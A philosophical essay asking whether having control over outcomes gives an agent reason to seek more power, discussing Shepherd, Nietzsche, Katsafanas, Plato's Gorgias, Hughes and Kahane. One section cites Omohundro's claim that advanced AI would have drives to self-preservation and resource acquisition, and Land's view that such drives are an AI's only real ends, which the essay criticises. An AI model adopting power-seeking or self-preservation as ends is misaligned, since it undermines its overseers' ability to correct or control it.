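# Whether Control over Outcomes Gives an Agent a Reason to Pursue Power or Capability

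## The question and its terms

In *Do we matter in the cosmos?* (2017), Nick Hughes imagines an agent that could set the course of distant stars. Such an agent would shape events on a far larger scale than any human has. Philosophers disagree about whether it would have some reason to be glad of this ability, to keep it, and perhaps to want more. Those who accept this natural view disagree about why it is true. Their dispute draws on the theory of value, the theory of reasons for action, the literature on importance and meaning in life, and the study of power in politics. A related dispute concerns whether almost any goal would give an artificial agent a reason to gain power.

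In this report, an "agent" is anything that can act on its aims. Joshua Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, holds that something unable to control anything is not an agent. If he is right, every agent already has some control, even if only over its own movements, and the question is whether it has a reason to want more.

### Influence, control, power and capability

Ordinary speech lets these words run into one another. A shared boiler is enough to pull them apart.

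An agent has causal influence on an outcome if it makes a difference to what happens, whether or not it foresees or intends that difference. Suppose Ines lives on the ground floor of a house of six flats, and the heat from her oven makes a man upstairs sleep badly. She has causal influence on his sleep. Control is influence that an agent can steer, so that the outcome depends on what the agent chooses. Ines has control over the temperature of her own room, because she can turn it up with a dial. Power is the ability to bring about a range of outcomes. If the landlord gives Ines the key to the boiler room, she gains power, because she can now heat the whole house or half of it, shut off the hot water, or drain the pipes before a frost. Some of this is power over others, because some of the outcomes are things that her neighbours do or undergo. A capability is any skill, resource or piece of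 knowledge that adds to an agent's power. The key is a capability, and so is her knowledge of which valve does what. Capabilities often need each other. For example, the key adds little for someone who cannot tell the valves apart.

The line between influence and control is harder to draw than the dial suggests. Shepherd describes a hopeless baseball player, Frankie, who shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings, and hits one. Frankie's intention led to the result he intended, but the home run was luck. On Shepherd's account, he lacks the capacity to do it again when the ball comes in an inch higher or his arms are a little more tired. Shepherd therefore measures control by how often an agent succeeds across a large and well-chosen set of circumstances in which the agent has the same intention and tries to carry it out. If Bill aims at the bullseye in 100 such circumstances and hits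 it 11 times, his degree of control over hitting it is 0.11. If landing within five inches counts as success, and he manages that 82 times, the figure is 0.82.

On this measure an agent has control only with respect to a particular intention, and Shepherd doubts that an agent's "total control" refers to anything precise. So a wish for more control may be a wish to carry out the same intention more reliably, or a wish to be able to carry out more intentions, which is better described as a wish for more power. Having large effects is not enough for control, since an agent that could nudge stars but not predict which way they would go would have enormous influence and almost no control.

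Daniel Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, also distinguishes causation from control, using ballistic trajectories and remote control as illustrations. Someone who throws a stone causes it to land where it does but cannot correct its path, whereas the pilot of a model aeroplane can steer it in flight. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control*, a glossary entry from cybernetics, gives both a narrow definition, choosing the inputs to a system so that it changes in a desired way, and a looser one, any constraining effect on a variable. By the looser definition, Ines's oven controls the temperature upstairs. The narrower definition suits a question about reasons better, because an agent can only have a reason to use or seek control where its choices make a difference.

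Power also has two meanings. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013) takes both from the Oxford English Dictionary: an ability to do or effect something, which theorists call "power-to", and command over other people, which they call "power-over". The dictionary's entry for the second meaning also lists control, influence and authority as near equivalents, so ordinary usage does little to separate these terms. Morriss and Pansardi, in *Power*, treat power as dispositional, meaning that it concerns what an agent could do, not what it is doing. Ines has as much power over the heating in July, when the boiler is off, as she has in January. Hobbes, by contrast, identified a man's power with his present means to some future apparent good, and so did not distinguish power from the capabilities that contribute to it. Distinguishing the two lets us ask whether a new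 skill or resource would expand what an agent can do.

### Value and reasons

Ines may want the key so that she can keep the flat warm, and want the flat warm so that her daughter sleeps better. Such a chain of reasons has to end at something whose goodness does not derive from the goodness of anything else, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the idea. The thing at the end of the chain has final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. The things before it have instrumental value, the value a thing has because of what it leads to. Someone who wants the key just to be the one who holds it treats power itself as the end of the chain. She may be mistaken, because people can value something for its own sake even if it has no final value.

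Many authors write "intrinsic value" where "final value" would be more exact. *Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard 2012, first published in 1983) argues that the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness differs from the contrast between ends and means. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) gives the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. An admirer may value the dress for its own sake and have no use for it, yet its value comes from its relation to Diana, not from anything in the dress itself. Power might be similar. What an agent can do depends partly on its surroundings (the key is of little use without a boiler), so someone who thinks power is good for its own sake need not think that its value lies wholly within the agent.

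What is good also differs from what is good for somebody. The encyclopedia gives the example of a villain in excellent health. His health is good for him, but one might still think it bad that he has it. A villain's power could likewise be good for him even if it is bad that he has it.

Here, "reason" means a normative reason, which is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. A motive, or motivating reason, is what moves the agent to act. Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, illustrates the difference with the example of jumping into a canal. If he jumps because of a false belief, he has a motive but no normative reason to jump. If he has not noticed that the canal is frozen, he has a normative reason not to jump, but it does not motivate him. Evidence that people crave power is evidence about their motives, and it leaves open whether they have a normative reason to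 get it.

Normative reasons can conflict. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason to keep quiet. Each is a pro tanto reason, meaning that it counts for or against an act but other reasons can outweigh it. What there is most reason to do depends on how all the reasons compare. If the embarrassment weighs more, one ought not to tell the joke; if neither reason outweighs the other, one may tell it but need not. So even a sound argument that power is good for something may establish only a pro tanto reason to want it. Whether anyone ought to pursue it also depends on what they would have to give up, the risks, and the other people involved.

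Philosophers disagree about what makes a consideration a reason, and their disagreement affects the case of the stars. On a simple desire-based view, a fact is a reason for an agent to act if it helps explain why the act would achieve something the agent desires. Ronnie wants to dance, so if people will be dancing at a party, that counts in favour of Ronnie's going. On a simple value-based view, the act must serve some end that is worth achieving. Now suppose an agent longs to steer stars and has no further purpose. On the desire-based view, this longing gives the agent some reason to acquire the ability, but on the value-based view the longing is not enough unless steering stars, or being able to, is itself worth something.

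Philosophers also dispute whether facts an agent is unaware of can affect what it ought to do. Judith Thomson imagined a person whose light switch, by a coincidence that nobody could foresee, will burn a neighbour when flipped. Thomson held that the person ought not to flip it. Others reply that a fact can bear on what an agent ought to do only if it is within the agent's perspective. The dispute matters a good deal for any agent that can influence more than it knows about.

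### Importance and meaning

Importance is how much difference something makes within a domain, so Ines may be important in the house but not in the city. Philosophers disagree about what kind of difference counts. Hughes points out that a mass of warm air can be significant in turning a storm into a hurricane even if the hurricane strikes only empty land and harms nobody, so at least one sense of significance requires causal influence but not value. In *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, Guy Kahane holds that the importance people worry about depends on how much difference a thing makes to the final value in a domain, compared with the other things there. In *On Keeping Things in Proportion*, Lovett and Riedener (2019) define a thing as important to the degree that it is fitting to care about it, and they rank the refugee crisis above Formula One.

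Meaning in life is what makes a person's life significant or worthwhile. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), most analytic philosophers think meaning is valuable for its own sake, comes in degrees, and is conceptually distinct from happiness and moral rightness. Someone wired to a machine that supplied pleasant experiences might be happy, but few would call that life meaningful. A scientific discovery can add meaning to a life without being an act of virtue. Many philosophers use "importance" as another word for meaning, but Kahane distinguishes the two because he thinks the leader of an intergalactic civilisation, however important, could still wonder whether her life had meaning.

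### Four claims about power

A person who says that it would be a fine thing to steer the stars could have any of these in mind:

1. Power is good in itself.
2. Influence makes its holder important, or the holder's life meaningful.
3. Power is useful for whatever one wants.
4. The ability to do good entitles one to take power.

All four count in favour of power in some way, which is probably why people shift from one to another. But they are logically independent, as changing the details of the boiler example will show.

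Suppose it is August, the house is empty, and Ines still has the key but wants neither heat nor anything heat could get her. If power is good in itself, her life contains something good because she has the key, even though she makes no difference to anyone, the key gets her nothing she wants, and there is nobody for whose sake she might claim more authority.

The tenants are old and the boiler is failing in January, so she goes down every night at two to restart it. She is now important within the house, and one might well think her winter meaningful. One can consistently think this and deny that the key has any value of its own. The key isn't much use to her either, since it only lets her restart the boiler and she would like to sleep. Her good work does not entitle her to anything the landlord has not handed over.

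Suppose instead that the boiler runs well but the neighbours are fussy about bath times. They will give a parking space, an evening's babysitting, or cash to whoever indulges them, so the key serves nearly any aim Ines might have. Nothing important depends on when people take their baths, so arranging it doesn't make her more important. The key is valuable to her only for what it gets her, and no great good is at stake that could justify her taking more power. Nick Bostrom's thesis that resources and a few other things help with a wide range of final goals is a general claim of this kind about artificial agents.

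The claim about entitlement can be illustrated by a version of the case in which Ines has no key. The landlord is abroad, water is creeping towards a neighbour's box of old letters, and Ines knows where the stopcock is. Perhaps she is entitled to force the door. If so, it is because of the good she can do, and one can accept this without thinking that control of the stopcock is worth having in itself. That control has hardly any other use, since the stopcock turns off only one pipe, and saving a box of letters doesn't make anyone important.

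The claims also differ in what they would give an agent reason to do. If power has final value, on a value-based view everyone has a pro tanto reason to want it, whatever else they want. Importance gives a reason only with the added premise that being important is worth something to the important person. Kahane, in *Importance, Fame, And Death*, accepts that premise for importance that comes from a positive impact and reflects the person's own agency. Usefulness gives a reason whose strength depends on the aim and on what the agent must give up. Entitlement is a permission, so Ines may be permitted to force a door that she has no reason to force.

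### From having control to seeking it

There are two ways to infer a reason to pursue power or capability from facts about control. The first is to infer that an agent has a reason to get more control because it already has some. For example, an agent that steers stars might conclude that it has a reason to try to steer galaxies. The second is to infer that an agent has a reason to gain control it lacks because it could gain it. For example, someone who finds the plans for a star-steering machine might take the fact that it would work as a reason to build it.

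Either inference can fail in a case where the other succeeds. Because Ines is responsible for the boiler, she has a reason to learn to read its pressure gauge, which would give her more control. A tenant with no duties in the cellar may have no reason to copy the key, even if she could. Conversely, in a house where nobody tends the boiler, a tenant may have a very good reason to get the key and, once she has it, no reason to want the key to the roof.

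Each inference therefore needs a further premise. The inference from control an agent could gain to a reason to gain it requires that the control would be worth having, or at least wanted, once the agent had it. The inference from control an agent already has to a reason to gain more requires either that whatever makes the present amount worth having also applies to the additional amount, or that the present amount is defective without the addition. What makes the first copy of the boiler key worth having, for example, may not make a second copy worth having. If it always did carry over in this way, and if Shepherd is right that every agent has some control, then every agent would always have a reason to seek more, however much it gained. Someone who holds that power is good in itself might accept this conclusion, since an agent can always have a pro tanto reason that other reasons nearly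 always outweigh.

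## The view that power is good in itself

Few people would envy Ines her key in August, when she wants nothing from it, so that case makes this view look weak. A fairer test keeps her wants but removes her need for the key to satisfy them. Suppose the landlord installs a system that learns what temperature each tenant likes and always supplies it. Ines now gets everything the key got her, without having to go down to the cellar at night. If she still loses something by handing in the key, it was valuable to her for more than the warmth.

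Many people would say that Ines does lose something, as a mountaineer does who takes a helicopter to the summit, but it is less clear what. If she misses the ability alone to heat the house, then the key should have been worth as much to her in August, when it sat in a drawer, as it was in January. More likely she misses the work, such as finding out which valve sticks and getting an old boiler through a frost. So the most promising version of the view is that using power against some difficulty is good in itself. Its best-known defender is Friedrich Nietzsche, the nineteenth-century German philosopher.

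### Power as overcoming resistance

In *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche calls good whatever heightens the feeling of power, and he describes happiness as the feeling that one's power is growing and that one is overcoming resistance. Readers have interpreted his phrase "will to power" as a theory of what the world is made of, a claim about human motives, and a plain love of domination. Bernard Reginster, in *The Affirmation of Life*, interprets it as the will to overcome resistance.

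A resistance is an obstacle to something a person wants, so nobody can want only power. A person must also want something else, such as to reach a summit or prove a theorem, before anything can stand in her way. On Reginster's reading, the will to power is therefore a desire about the pursuit of other desires. Someone who has it wants to struggle for what she wants and to succeed.

The desire to overcome resistance is odd because it includes wanting the resistance. A chess player who cares only about winning could play only beginners, but one who wants to overcome resistance looks for opponents who might beat her. When she does win, she needs a stronger opponent. On Reginster's reading, Nietzsche also thinks that if overcoming is good, the suffering it involves is part of that good and not merely something to endure for its sake.

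Power in this sense is an activity, and it can decrease as power in the ordinary sense, the ability to bring about outcomes, increases. An agent that steers stars by turning a dial can bring about an enormous range of outcomes but overcomes almost nothing. It is clearer to call the activity "overcoming" and to keep "power" for the ability.

Nietzsche may not have thought that everyone has a reason to seek overcoming. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Ethics*, he offered his picture of a flourishing life only to "higher types", people whose psychological and physical make-up suits them to it. A claim that all agents have this reason needs an argument that does not depend on temperament.

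### Katsafanas's argument

Paul Katsafanas (2013), in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics*, offers an argument for this view. He is a constitutivist, meaning he tries to derive what agents have reason to do from what action is. Constitutivists often compare action with chess. Playing chess requires trying for checkmate, so anyone who plays has a reason to make moves that lead to it. Unlike chess, acting is not something people can give up, so if action has a built-in aim, the reasons that come from that aim apply to every agent.

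Katsafanas thinks that action has two such aims. One is to determine one's own conduct in a way that one approves of, and would still approve of if one knew more about the motives behind it. The other is to encounter and overcome resistance. Robertson (2017), in *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism*, sets out the case in detail, and in outline it goes like this:

1. Every action comes from a drive.
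2. Whatever a drive moves an agent to do aims at encountering and overcoming resistance.
3. So every action has this aim.
4. An agent who has an aim has a pro tanto reason to fulfil it.
5. So every agent has a pro tanto reason to encounter and overcome resistance.
6. An agent who acts is committed to approving of what moves her, and so to approving of the will to power.
7. So she should reject any value that conflicts with it.

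**Does every action come from a drive?** In *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology* (2013), Katsafanas describes a drive as a disposition that gives the agent an evaluative outlook. It aims at a kind of activity, and particular goals are occasions for that activity. A creative drive might lead someone to paint this year and compose the next, and finishing a picture does not satisfy it for long. This seems right for painters but less so for someone buying a bus ticket, whose desire for the ticket ends when she has one. In *The Foundations of Agency* (2016), Leffler argues that ordinary desires explain much of what Katsafanas uses drives to explain, and that some actions can aim in the opposite direction. If so, the argument applies at most to actions that come from drives.

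Katsafanas claims that whatever a drive produces aims at resistance, by which he means resistance that suits the activity. People don't injure themselves to make breakfast more challenging, for example. He also considers a difficult case for his claim, loafing on the couch in front of a lowbrow sitcom. He answers that even this involves a little resistance, because one must follow the programme, hold oneself up, and put aside desires to do something else.

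This answer shows that couch-sitters meet resistance, but not that they aim at it. Huddleston (2016), in *Normativity and the Will to Power*, compares resistance to the use of energy. Probably every action uses energy, but actions don't aim at using it, and using it isn't what makes them actions. Resistance might likewise be a by-product. We can test this by offering the agent the same result without the resistance. A mountaineer would turn down a helicopter ride to the summit, which suggests that he wants the resistance. A man fetching insulin for his daughter would be delighted to find the lift working, and the couch-sitter would accept better cushions, which suggests that they don't.

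Katsafanas can reply that a drive can have an aim its owner is unaware of. But an aim that never shows in what a person chooses, regrets or feels relieved about is hard to tell from no aim at all. A reviewer of his later book, *The Nietzschean Self*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls the claim that all human action aims at overcoming resistance "rather incredible", and the couch example illustrates why. Huddleston prefers a simpler account, on which an action is behaviour guided by some goal that the agent represents to itself. On this account, every action has an aim, but actions need not all share the same one.

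On a desire-based view of reasons, having an aim more or less gives an agent a reason to pursue it. On a value-based view, that depends on whether the aim is worth achieving. Huddleston doubts that the comparison with chess helps. Chess players aim at checkmate because the rules already make it the way to win, so chess isn't an example of an aim that creates a standard.

He also imagines some powerful and misguided economists who spray a potion into the air that makes everyone strive in every action to satisfy their own preferences as fully as possible, at the expense of striving for power. The new aim is inescapable. If Katsafanas says that people now have overriding reason to pursue it, then the standing of overcoming always depended on whether such a potion was in the air. If he says that preference satisfaction is not the true aim of action, he seems to have decided beforehand which aims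 agents ought to have. Katsafanas could accept the first answer and point out that he claims only pro tanto reasons. Overcoming would then matter to us much as dancing matters to Ronnie, except that we can't lose the desire for it.

The philosopher David Enoch similarly objects that being unable to help doing something is no better ground for saying you should do it than the fact that you are doing it. Katsafanas answers that the aim provides the reason and that its inescapability only makes the reason universal. But Huddleston replies that Katsafanas is still inferring what people have reason to do from a description of what they aim at.

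**Does approval of the will to power require putting it first?** Robertson introduces Christine, who values compassion, equality, peacefulness and the absence of suffering. Katsafanas thinks at least some of these values conflict with the will to power. He argues that she must give up those that conflict with it, because she can revise her other values but cannot act without the will to power.

Even if Christine must approve of the will to power as a motive, she need not rank it above everything else. A teacher may be glad of her ambition because it gets her lessons written, and still think that kindness to a struggling pupil matters more when the two conflict. Robertson similarly argues that Katsafanas's argument might show that Christine has some reason to take on more demanding projects, but it would not follow that she has more reason to take them on than to leave them alone.

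Critics ask why anyone should perform actions, as Katsafanas defines them, when they could do something very similar that lacks the required aims. He replies that they have no such option, because deciding to do the other thing would itself be an action. But this reply works only if nearly any intentional activity counts as an action, and nearly any activity then meets the aim of overcoming to some degree. Someone sitting on a couch is already doing what action requires, so it is unclear why they should do more.

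Katsafanas answers that the will to power is present in every action, so a person who systematically neglects it is constantly ignoring reasons. He allows that after hours on a philosophical problem, a tired person may have most reason to watch television, but he argues that over a lifetime of television the neglected reasons accumulate. The reasons for resting accumulate too. If rest is pleasant enough to outweigh philosophy on one afternoon, it is not obvious why it wouldn't over a thousand such afternoons. Perhaps rest becomes less rewarding with repetition and philosophy doesn't, but that would be a fact about rest and philosophy, and it would not follow from the nature of action.

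Even if every step held, the argument would establish only that every agent is committed to valuing power, not that power has final value. Katsafanas responds that to be a value is simply to be valued by us. Anyone who thinks that people can value worthless things will want a further argument.

### Land on drives as the only real ends

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro listed some drives that almost any goal would require an advanced AI to have, including self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity. Most people who accept the list treat these drives as means to the system's final goal. Nick Land, a British philosopher who writes about technology and capitalism, makes the bolder claim that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Pollack quotes and criticises Land's blog post in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Land argues from history that nature has never produced a final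 value except by the overgrowth of an instrumental one. He gives the most importance to the drive for more intelligence.

Pollack finds it plausible that love, loyalty and honour began as aids to passing on genes, but he objects to Land's further claim that it is hopeless to look outside nature for ends. He regards that claim as a statement of faith and thinks that only God could supply such ends.

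One can resist Land's conclusion without going that far, because his own history of values counts against it. If an instrumental value can grow into a final one, then there are final values besides the original drives. A father who loves his adopted son really does aim at the son's welfare, not at spreading his genes, whatever explains why humans can love children.

Land also needs a premise linking what selection favours to what is worth having. Even if minds that seek growth and intelligence will outlast minds that don't, that only predicts which minds will exist. It bears on what is good only if lasting, or winning, is a mark of goodness, and almost nobody would accept what that premise implies. Inside a human body, selection favours tumour cells that divide faster than their neighbours, at least until the body dies. Nor does selection always favour capability. Some cave fish have lost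 their sight and tapeworms have lost their guts, so if selection determined which ends are worth pursuing, blindness would be a worthwhile end for those fish.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) defends a similar position more carefully. The essay grants that intelligence does not imply human morality and that very strange minds are possible. It denies only that we should expect a reflective, self-improving intelligence to stay bound to some thin goal left over from its training. That claim could be true even if none of the surviving goals were good.

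Some of Land's defenders add that the growth of intelligence is the only process we know of that can generate new value. If that is why it matters, its value is instrumental, because it matters for what it generates.

Land also has an argument that does not rely on selection. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him far more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land asks whether Gandhi should trust anything above intelligence as a guide to what to do. He says that anyone who stops to think about the answer already trusts thinking. This has some force, but relying on thought to settle a question does not commit anyone to wanting ever more of it. Gandhi could also think hard and decide to look for a safer pill.

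### Socrates against Polus and Callicles

The classic case against the view that power is good in itself is in Plato's *Gorgias* (here in W. R. M. Lamb's 1925 translation). Polus, a young student of rhetoric, admires orators and despots because they can kill, banish or rob whomever they like. Socrates replies that they have the least power of anyone in their cities, because they do what seems best to them but practically nothing that they wish.

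Socrates points out that people do many things for the sake of something else. They swallow bitter medicine for health and risk sea voyages for wealth. They wish for the good they expect from these things, not for the things themselves. A despot who banishes a rival because he thinks it will benefit him, when in fact it will ruin him, has done what seemed best but has not got what he wished for. Polus has already agreed that power is good for the person who has it, and that doing whatever one thinks fit without intelligence is an evil. So unless despots know what is good, their ability to do as they think fit is not power.

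The conclusion about the word "power" depends on Polus's admission that power is always good for its holder, which he should not have made. In the ordinary sense, the despot plainly had the power to banish his rival, and he ruined himself by using it. The argument still supports the claim that an ability to do whatever seems best need not be good for anyone, including its holder, if the holder is wrong about what is best.

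Callicles, who takes over from Polus, is harder to embarrass. He holds that by nature the stronger should rule and have more, and that living well means letting one's appetites grow large and having the courage and intelligence to satisfy them. Socrates compares this to a life spent filling leaky jars. Callicles replies that a man whose jars are full lives like a stone, and that the pleasure is in the pouring. This resembles Katsafanas's account of drives, in which reaching a goal immediately prompts a search for a new occasion to express the drive.

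In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates asks Callicles whether a man with a permanent itch lives well if he can scratch it all his life. Callicles eventually concedes that some pleasures are better than others, so he needs a standard other than the size of an appetite to say which. The same problem arises for the view that overcoming resistance is good in itself. Someone who spends thirty years learning to recite a telephone directory backwards overcomes a great deal of resistance. A defender of the view can call this a splendid life or say that the task must also have some value.

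Later in the dialogue, Socrates seems to grant that power is useful, since a person who wants to avoid suffering wrong must be a ruler, or even a despot, or else a friend of the existing government. But he adds that a friend of a bad government has to become like it and is then likely to do wrong, which Socrates thinks is worse than suffering it. He also mentions the ship's pilot, who brings his passengers safely to harbour and charges a modest fare. The pilot does not boast, because he does not know which of them he has benefited by saving them from drowning.

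Defenders of power can reply that misused power is bad because of its results, and that it may still have some final value which those results outweigh. A villain's good health is a comparable case. This is a fair answer to Socrates, Polus's opponent, since showing that a thing is sometimes bad on balance does not show that it has no value of its own. But Socrates can accept that a wise person's power is good for its own sake and still insist that power is good only when its holder is wise. The example of the Diana dress shows that final value can depend on something outside the thing that has it. The two sides then disagree about whether a fool's power has final value, and it is hard to say what is good about that power, particularly if the fool never uses it. Hughes, who denies that power has final value, does not have to settle this disagreement.

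The other reply denies that there is a good for the despot to be ignorant of. If values arise only through valuing, as Katsafanas holds, then nobody can be wrong about the good in the way Socrates has in mind. But Katsafanas agrees with Socrates that a despot can do what seems best to him and still fall short of acting fully. He thinks an agent is fully active only if she would still approve of her act after learning what moved her. A despot might banish his rival in what he takes to be the public interest, yet be ashamed to discover that he did it out of fear. Katsafanas would say this despot needed to know his own motive, while Socrates would say he needed to know what is good.

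### Other people and large processes

Suppose overcoming resistance is good in itself, despite these difficulties. Would that give anyone a reason to rule over others or to steer stars?

Other people can put up resistance. A tennis player needs an opponent, and a strong one is better than a weak one. But the ability to make people do things tends to remove resistance. A despot whose subjects all obey him has less to overcome than a teacher with unruly students. He might therefore look for people who don't obey him yet. If he already values conquest, the view gives him a reason to attack a stronger neighbour, and a reason to move on once he has won.

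Katsafanas has no obvious way to rule this despot out, unless the despot would stop approving of conquest once he understood his motives. Some of the values that Christine is supposed to give up, such as compassion and peacefulness, are the ones that would have restrained him. Compassionate work such as nursing also involves plenty of difficulty, so a person who wants to overcome resistance need not want to dominate anyone. But although the view does not recommend domination over nursing, it offers little protection against someone who prefers domination.

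The size of the outcome matters even less. Difficulty depends on how an agent's abilities compare with its task, so a larger task is not always harder. If turning one dial moves a star and turning another moves a galaxy, moving the galaxy is no harder. Repairing a boiler in the dark with poor tools would be harder than either. Philosophers dispute whether difficulty also makes an achievement valuable, but that value, too, would come from the difficulty and not from the size of the outcome.

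The view does support gaining some capabilities. An agent that never improves soon runs out of resistance it can overcome, so a pianist has a reason to practise until she can manage a harder sonata. She has no such reason to buy a piano that plays itself, though it would produce more music with fewer mistakes. On this view, a tool is worth having only if it lets the agent take on harder work. An agent that already steers stars by turning a dial would do better to learn the piano, because turning the dial involves no resistance to overcome.

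## Causal reach and cosmic significance

When people imagine steering stars, most are struck by the stars' size and distance, and by our inability to affect them, rather than by how difficult the task would be. Pascal wrote that the infinite spaces around his short life terrified him, and the astronomer Carl Sagan called the Earth a mote of dust in a sunbeam. If our smallness makes us insignificant, an agent whose effects reached other galaxies might escape insignificance, and so might have a reason to want such effects even if producing them were as easy as turning a dial.

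Some philosophers think this worry is confused. Bernard Williams took cosmic significance to be objective value, which does not depend on what anyone finds valuable, and held that none exists in a world without God. Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, replies that the size of the universe would then be irrelevant. If nature cannot contain objective value, a universe the size of a matchbox would have none either. So something else must be troubling people who look at the night sky and feel small. Kahane and Hughes both think the worry makes sense, but they disagree about what it is.

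### Hughes on causal power

Hughes holds that we feel cosmically insignificant because we have so little causal power. He also holds that we have no reason to despair over this, because power is valuable only as a means to other things.

Hughes illustrates causal significance with a mass of warm air that turns a storm into a hurricane. A forest fire that starts at the same time on the other side of the world is insignificant in that chain of events because it makes no difference to the hurricane. Hughes thinks that in the history of the universe we are more like the fire, because the rest of the universe will carry on after we are gone as if nothing had happened.

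He gives several pieces of evidence for the psychological claim. Writers who lament our insignificance describe how little space and time we take up, and none he quotes mentions that we might be one civilisation among many. His own sense of insignificance stays the same when he imagines a universe full of life, and if anything gets worse when he imagines a barren one. People seem to have rarely felt insignificant when they believed in a small universe with the Earth at its centre. Religious faith may comfort people partly because prayer, if it worked, would give them a share in God's power. He also expects that we would feel rather pleased with ourselves if we could steer the stars.

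The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. A medieval farmer had no more power over the stars than we do, so such power can't explain why he felt more significant than we do, if he did. Hughes suggests that the same amount of influence counts for more in a smaller universe. That may be right, but the farmer also believed that God was watching him, and that belief alone might explain the feeling.

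Hughes compares power with cash, which is worth having only for what it buys. Friendship, justice, knowledge, music and the fate of our species matter to us, and none of them depends much on controlling distant galaxies. He calls despair over our lack of such control a form of narcissism. So he thinks the feeling of insignificance is unjustified, even though it can be explained.

Kahane thinks that we never craved power over the universe for its own sake and would gain nothing from that power alone. One could accept either claim without the other, or think instead that we do crave such power and are right to.

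### Kahane's argument from being alone

An accident may fill several pages of the Didcot Gazette, earn a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire, and go unmentioned in a history of England. It is just as bad in every case, but a wider view includes more other things that deserve attention. Widening the view to the whole universe adds almost nothing but empty space, though Kahane thinks people expect it to have the same effect. One person's agony stands out less among rows of fellow sufferers, but a lone sufferer's agony matters just as much in a vast hall as in a closet.

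On this account, a thing's importance can change while the thing itself stays the same. If Shakespeare had died very young, Ben Jonson would have been far more important in Elizabethan literature, even with the same plays and the same influence. Kahane applies the idea to the universe in what he calls the Solitary Significance Argument:

1. How important something is, relative to a domain, depends on how much difference it makes to the overall final value there, compared with other things in the domain.
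2. So how important something is on the cosmic scale depends on how much difference it makes to the final value of the entire universe, compared with other things.
3. If only one thing in the universe has final value, the value of the universe just is the value of that thing, and so that thing makes the greatest possible difference.
4. Life on Earth has final value.
5. So if nothing outside the Earth has final value, life on Earth is important on the cosmic scale.

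Nearly everyone accepts step 4. Pessimists accept it too, because the value can be negative. If life on Earth is a disaster and nothing else has value, it makes the whole universe bad. Step 3 holds whether we measure the difference a thing makes by its share of the total or by what the universe would lack if it had never existed. The conclusion depends on our being alone, which Kahane does not claim to know. He grants that if the universe is full of intelligent life, we have almost no cosmic importance.

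The condition in step 5 is also stricter than it may seem. If a canyon has some final value even when nobody ever sees it, then so do the canyons on Mars and on trillions of other planets, and together they might outweigh the value of everything on Earth. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to look at the night sky and feel insignificant because of all those canyons. He says we must hold either that canyons have value only when someone contemplates them, or that no amount of their value could outweigh the value of beings that think and feel. Either view would save the argument, but someone who believes that nature has value of its own may want more reason to accept one.

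The argument concerns life on Earth as a whole. It singles out humans only if human lives and achievements are worth far more than those of other animals. Even then, each person is one among billions. Kahane allows a few exceptions, such as the Buddha and Hitler, who made a great difference on Earth and would be cosmically important if there is nobody elsewhere in the universe. The rest of us are insignificant because there are so many other people on Earth, regardless of the size of the universe.

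### A worked example

Suppose the Earth holds 100 units of final value. Lovett and Riedener propose a formula for importance that suits this case:

I(f) = NM(f) / NM(U)

Here f is the thing in question, U is the universe, and NM is "normative mass", or how much a thing contains of whatever matters for its own sake. Kahane does not commit himself to this formula, but he says that in simple cases we can think of importance as a fixed amount divided among things in proportion to the difference they make.

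| Situation | Units due to the Earth | Units in the universe | Earth's share | Planets within its reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is alone | 100 | 100 | 100% | 1 |
| It is one of 10,000 equal civilisations | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
| It is alone and can move a million lifeless planets | 100 | 100 | 100% | 1,000,001 |
| It is one of 10,000 and can move a million lifeless planets | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1,000,001 |
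| It is one of 10,000 and adds 1 unit to each of the others | 10,099 | 1,009,999 | about 1% | 10,000 |

When the other civilisations appear, the Earth's share falls by a factor of 10,000, although nothing on Earth has changed and its causal reach is the same. Moving a million lifeless planets extends its reach enormously and leaves its share where it was. Adding a single unit to each of the other civilisations raises its share about a hundredfold. (That last figure follows Kahane in crediting the Earth with value it brings about elsewhere, whereas Lovett and Riedener's formula counts only what a thing contains.)

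A civilisation that is alone cannot increase its share of the universe's value. If it settled fifty planets and created fifty times as much value, the universe would be much better, but its share would still be 100%. This is a problem for the suggestion in Kahane's earlier article that greater causal powers might make us even more significant by letting us make a greater difference to what matters. In his later article, he says that if we are alone, life on Earth is already as important as anything can be. The two claims are consistent only if importance depends partly on the total amount of value, not just on shares of it.

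Adding up good and bad also raises a problem, which Kahane illustrates with Napoleon in *Importance, Fame, And Death*. If the good and the harm Napoleon did cancelled out, the net difference he made would be zero, yet he was obviously important. Kahane suggests counting the difference Napoleon made to which things had value, good or bad, but is not sure that this works. Lovett and Riedener avoid the problem by letting joy and suffering both add to normative mass. A universe that contains nothing of value still has a mass of zero, and they are happy to leave importance there undefined, since calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

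A smaller share may not change what an agent has most reason to do. Lovett and Riedener describe a donor whose hundred dollars feeds Joanna, a drought victim, and who then learns that millions of others are starving. They think her gift is less important than it seemed, but spending the money on priority boarding is less important by the same factor, so she still has much more reason to feed Joanna. If they are right, discovering 10,000 civilisations would not change what people on Earth have most reason to do about famine on Earth. It would give them a reason to reach those civilisations only if they could do something worthwhile there.

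### The orbit turner

Hughes's example of steering stars does not separate power from value, because he imagines bending the universe "to fit our purposes". Those purposes would probably include settling other planets or making art on an enormous scale, so we might feel pleased with ourselves because of the settlements and the art rather than the power itself.

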